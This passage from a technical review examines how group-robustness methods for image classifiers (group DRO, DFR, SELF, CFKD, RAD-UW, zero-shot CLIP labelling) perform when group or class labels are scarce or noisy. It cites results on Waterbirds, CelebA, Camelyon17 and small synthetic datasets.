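SSA's loss on CelebA probably comes from its predictor. When the number of labelled blond men fell from 18 to eight, the predictor's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 75.7% on blond men and from 95.1% to 92.7% on blond women. Even the small drop on blond women matters, because the training set has 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men. If the same error rates held throughout the training set, the predictor would label about 1,670 blond women as men and identify 1,050 blond men correctly. Only 39% of the people it labelled as blond men would then be blond men, compared with 51% at the 10% budget.

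Group DRO still reached a WGA of 86.7% with these groups, so it can tolerate a minority group that consists mostly of majority examples.

With 5% of the labels on CelebA, Ghosal and Li got a higher WGA from a predictor trained only on the labelled images than from SSA's more elaborate one. The simpler predictor reached 87.5% with hard labels and 89.4% with probabilities, compared with 86.7% and 87.8% for SSA's. One possible reason is that balancing the pseudo-labels helps SSA identify more of the blond men but also makes it mislabel more blond women. Nam and colleagues found that a predictor without pseudo-labels was right on 68.7% of blond men and 96.3% of blond women. At those rates, 53% of the images it labelled as blond men would be correct. This explanation is tentative because Ghosal and Li trained their predictor somewhat differently.

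### Tuning with six labelled images

LaBonte and colleagues reduced the group labels further, to 1% of half the validation set, which is six images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. They report that SELF is robust to this reduction and retains more of its accuracy than DFR.

DFR refits its last layer on the group-labelled examples, so on Waterbirds it fits a layer with 2,048 inputs to six images. SELF uses those examples only to choose hyperparameters, and finetunes the last layer on 20 to 500 other examples that need class labels but no group labels. The comparison therefore favours SELF if class labels are much easier to get than group labels.

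Six images also provide little information about which hyperparameters are best. If the images are sampled at random, the chance that the six include no waterbirds on land is 49%, and the chance that the 99 CelebA images include no blond men is 40%. SELF's grid has only 27 settings, and the method's robustness suggests that many of them work about equally well on these datasets. That may not be true on other datasets.

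### Small datasets with extreme correlations

All these experiments kept the full training set and a network pretrained on other data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which Delzer and Bender published in April 2026, tests a harder setting. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller image network, from random weights on five datasets:

- **Squares:** the class is the brightness of a small square, and the spurious attribute is the brightness of the background.
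- **CelebA Smiling:** the class is whether a person smiles, and the spurious attribute is the opacity of an added watermark.
- **CelebA Blond:** the class is blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender.
- **Camelyon17:** the class is whether a tissue image shows cancer, and the spurious attribute is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- **Follicles:** the class is the maturity of an ovarian follicle, and the spurious attribute is its size.

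The first four datasets have 800 training and 200 validation images each and come in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class follows the correlation. In the asymmetric version, only one class follows it, and the other is evenly split. Each minority group has eight training images and two validation images. Follicles is a real dataset of 1,507 images, which Delzer and Bender did not alter.

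They applied every correction method to the same ERM networks, once with true group labels and once with labels from clustering. The table gives WGA, with a dash where clustering produced no usable labels. The last column shows results for counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which uses no group labels.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR, true | DFR, clustered | Group DRO, true | Group DRO, clustered | CFKD |
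|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 50.3% | 49.0% | 88.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 50.0% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 56.0% | 78.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% | 18.8% | 4.8% | 40.8% | 51.2% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 1.5% | – | 42.7% | – | 84.4% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 35.8% | – | 39.4% | – | 52.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 41.8% | – | 43.0% | – | 67.9% |
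| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 23.0% | – | 53.9% | – | 45.9% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% | 57.5% | 75.6% | 38.6% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 59.3% | 66.7% |

With true labels, DFR averages 35.8% over the nine rows and group DRO averages 48.4%, compared with 22.3% for ERM and 63.4% for CFKD. Both label-based methods do far worse here than on the standard benchmarks, partly because of the experiment's design.

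Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch. Here it started from a network that, in most cases, already classified every training image correctly, so the group losses were close to zero and provided little training signal. The results show how well group DRO repairs a biased network, and they may underestimate how well it would perform if it trained a network from scratch on the same images.

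DFR had the same problem because Delzer and Bender refitted the last layer on training images, to avoid giving DFR extra data. On every dataset except Follicles, the refitting set had 32 images, and the network already classified most or all of them correctly. On Follicles, the set had 372 images, and the network classified 81.6% of them correctly. DFR had the highest WGA of the methods in the table on that dataset, but the published scores are consistent with test groups of about 25 images, so its lead over CFKD is a single image.

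### Counterfactual images instead of group labels

CFKD adds new minority examples to the training data instead of reweighting the existing ones:

1. A generative model makes small changes to each image until the biased network predicts the other class.
2. A teacher, meant to be a human expert, judges whether the changed image really belongs to the other class.
3. If it does not, the change must have affected something other than the core feature, such as the watermark. The image keeps its original class label and joins the training data.
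4. The last layer of the network trains on the enlarged dataset.

If the network relies on the watermark, step 1 tends to produce smiling people with the watermark typical of non-smiling people, a combination missing from the training set. CFKD can therefore work even when a minority group is empty, unlike group DRO and DFR.

But CFKD still needs a lot of supervision. Delzer and Bender generated four changed images for every training and validation image, so the teacher had to judge about 4,000 images for a dataset of 1,000. A person who knew the spurious attribute could annotate it in all 1,000 originals with fewer judgements. In the experiments, the teacher was a network trained on group-balanced data, which would not exist in practice. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered WGA from 42.1% to 36.2%, and Delzer and Bender could not find the reason.

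### Group labels from clustered explanations

The clustered labels come from SpRAy, which computes a heatmap for each image, showing how much each part of the image contributed to the network's prediction. It then clusters these heatmaps, because images that the network classifies by their watermark should have similar heatmaps. A person inspects the clusters and decides which ones reflect the spurious attribute.

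This worked reliably only on Squares. Delzer and Bender obtained no usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions. On CelebA Blond, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender, and on Camelyon17 one cluster consisted of images with a black bar across them. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they outlined the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They also knew which attribute to look for, which a practitioner might not.

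On the five versions with both kinds of labels, switching from true to clustered labels lowered DFR's mean WGA from 44.0% to 38.6% and group DRO's from 51.2% to 48.7%. Two large changes nearly cancelled out in group DRO's average. Its WGA fell by 37 points on asymmetric Camelyon17, where about a third of the labels in one class were wrong, and rose by 36 points on symmetric CelebA Smiling, although only six of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there.

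Worse labels are unlikely to have caused that rise. Delzer and Bender attribute such fluctuations to selecting models with two validation images per minority group. They also selected models by average group accuracy, which can improve while WGA falls. The study is therefore strong evidence that these methods are unreliable on very small datasets, but its results don't separate the effect of wrong labels from that of chance.

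### What random errors do to group balancing

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, isolate the effect of wrong labels mathematically. They assume two equally common classes and two values of the spurious attribute, and that each attribute label is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the image. Let $\pi$ be the share of the data in each of the two minority groups. The share that carries the label of one minority group is then

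$$\tilde{\pi} = (1-p)\,\pi + p\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi\right)$$

The second term consists of majority examples with a wrong label. Because the majority groups are so much larger, a small error rate can add as many false minority examples as there are true ones. After subsampling to equal group sizes by the noisy labels, the true share of each minority group is

$$\pi_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{(1-p)\,\pi}{4\tilde{\pi}} + \frac{p\,\pi}{4\left(\frac{1}{2} - \tilde{\pi}\right)}$$

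The first term counts correctly labeled minority examples, and the second counts those mislabeled as majority. Without errors, the result is 25% per group. With random labels ($p = 50\%$), the result is the original $\pi$, so balancing has no effect.

Stromberg and colleagues prove that WGA falls smoothly between these two extremes, from the level of perfect balancing to that of ERM. With unlimited data, subsampling and weighting give the same result. The proof covers a linear layer trained with squared loss and assumes that features vary in the same way within every group and that core and spurious features are uncorrelated within groups.

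The table applies these equations to a correlation of 95%, as in Waterbirds. The last column assumes that each feature shifts the group means by two standard deviations to either side of the midpoint:

| Wrong attribute labels | Minority share after "balancing" | WGA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 97.7% |
| 5% | 25% | 95.9% |
| 10% | 16% | 93.9% |
| 20% | 9% | 89.2% |
| 50% | 5% | 80.8% |

In this example, a 5% error rate halves the minority share but lowers WGA by less than two points. This fits LaBonte and colleagues' finding that partial balance gives much of the gain on CelebA. The loss would be larger with a stronger spurious feature or a small refitting set, where errors also reduce the number of minority examples available to train the layer.

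### The case for ignoring group labels

ERM makes no use of group labels, so errors in them can't affect it. Stromberg and colleagues conclude that a good method should share this property but have a higher WGA. Their method, RAD-UW, is a group-inference version of last-layer retraining:

1. Fit a linear layer to the network's features, with a very strong penalty on the sum of the absolute weights.
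2. Treat the examples this layer misclassifies as the minority.
3. Fit a new last layer to all the data, with a larger weight on the inferred minority.

DFR uses the same type of penalty for the opposite purpose, to favour core features on group-balanced data. On unbalanced data, a strong penalty should leave only the spurious features, because they predict the class best there. The method that relies on this should therefore fail, like EIIL, where the core feature is the stronger predictor.

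Stromberg and colleagues report that, on several public datasets, RAD-UW beats methods that train on group labels once 5% of those labels are wrong, and does only slightly worse than those methods when all labels are correct. They consider such error rates realistic because earlier research found that up to 40% of human class labels for images can be wrong, and they expect attribute labels to be about as noisy. Delzer and Bender also describe CelebA's attribute labels as inconsistent and partly inaccurate.

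SSA's results show that this advice doesn't apply to every method. In CelebA, with random errors of 5%, only 54% of the images labeled as blond men would actually show blond men. With SSA's predictor at the 5% budget, the figure was lower, about 39%, but group DRO still reached a WGA of 86.7%. One difference is that a predictor's mistakes are not random. Like GIC's mistakes on short-haired women, they probably concentrate on ambiguous images, which may resemble the minority group enough to be useful in training. Group DRO also adjusts its weights according to the losses instead of fixing them based on the noisy group sizes.

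A second objection is that RAD-UW still needs some correct group labels. Stromberg and colleagues assume a small, clean, fully annotated set for choosing hyperparameters. Someone with such a set could instead refit the last layer on it with DFR and ignore the noisy labels. RAD-UW makes most sense when the clean set is too small for refitting but large enough for tuning.

### Wrong class labels

Errors in the class labels are a bigger problem for group inference, because many of these methods select examples whose label disagrees with a model's prediction. Suppose a reference model relies only on the background in Waterbirds, and 10% of the class labels are wrong. The error set then contains about 456 mislabelled majority images and 216 correctly labelled minority images, so only 32% of it consists of the minority images the method is meant to find.

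In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) find that RAD and the version of SELF that selects misclassified examples both lose much of their worst-group accuracy when some class labels are wrong. SELF is especially vulnerable because it keeps the examples with the highest loss, which are the most likely to be mislabelled. Training the reference model with a noise-resistant loss doesn't help, because a more accurate model still disagrees with the wrong labels and the mislabelled examples remain in the error set.

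One proposal is to correct the labels first by giving each example the majority label of its $k$ nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. Group inference then proceeds as usual. If all the neighbours truly belong to the same class and 10% of their labels are wrong, a vote among 11 neighbours is wrong about 0.03% of the time. At 30% noise, it is wrong 7.8% of the time, so noisier labels require more neighbours.

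The correction depends on each class forming a compact cluster, which is least certain for minority examples. If the nearest neighbours of a waterbird on land are mostly landbirds on land, the vote replaces its correct label with a wrong one and removes the kind of example that group inference needs. Stromberg and colleagues also use features from a network trained on clean labels, although they cite evidence that features are fairly robust to noise. They do not recommend the same correction for group labels, because groups separate less clearly than classes in feature space.

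### Group labels from pretrained models

Pretrained vision-language models such as CLIP can also supply group labels, because they can measure how well an image matches a written description. To label the background of a Waterbirds image, a practitioner can compare the image with descriptions of land and water and choose the better match. This is called zero-shot labelling because it requires no labelled examples of the attribute.

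Ghosal and Li compared zero-shot labels with those from a predictor trained on 5% of the validation set. They used both as hard labels in group DRO and as probabilities in PG-DRO:

| Source of group labels | Waterbirds, hard | Waterbirds, probabilities | CelebA, hard | CelebA, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 87.6% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% |
| Predictor, 5% of validation labels | 87.5% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
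| True labels on all examples | 90.7% | – | 88.7% | – |

The zero-shot labels were about as useful as 60 annotated images on Waterbirds or 988 on CelebA. When used as probabilities, they gave results within 1.3 points of those from true labels on Waterbirds and matched them on CelebA. Probabilities again did better than hard labels in all four comparisons, by 1.0 to 1.9 points.

Ghosal and Li list the zero-shot runs as using no group labels, but they say they select models in their image experiments by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. These results therefore don't show how the method performs without any group labels.

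Zero-shot labelling also requires someone to describe the spurious attribute in words. Land, water and gender are easy to describe and common in captions, but a hospital's colour cast or the opacity of a watermark may be much harder to label this way. The labeller can also be biased. If it associates blond hair with women, most of its mistakes will be on blond men, the group whose labels matter most.
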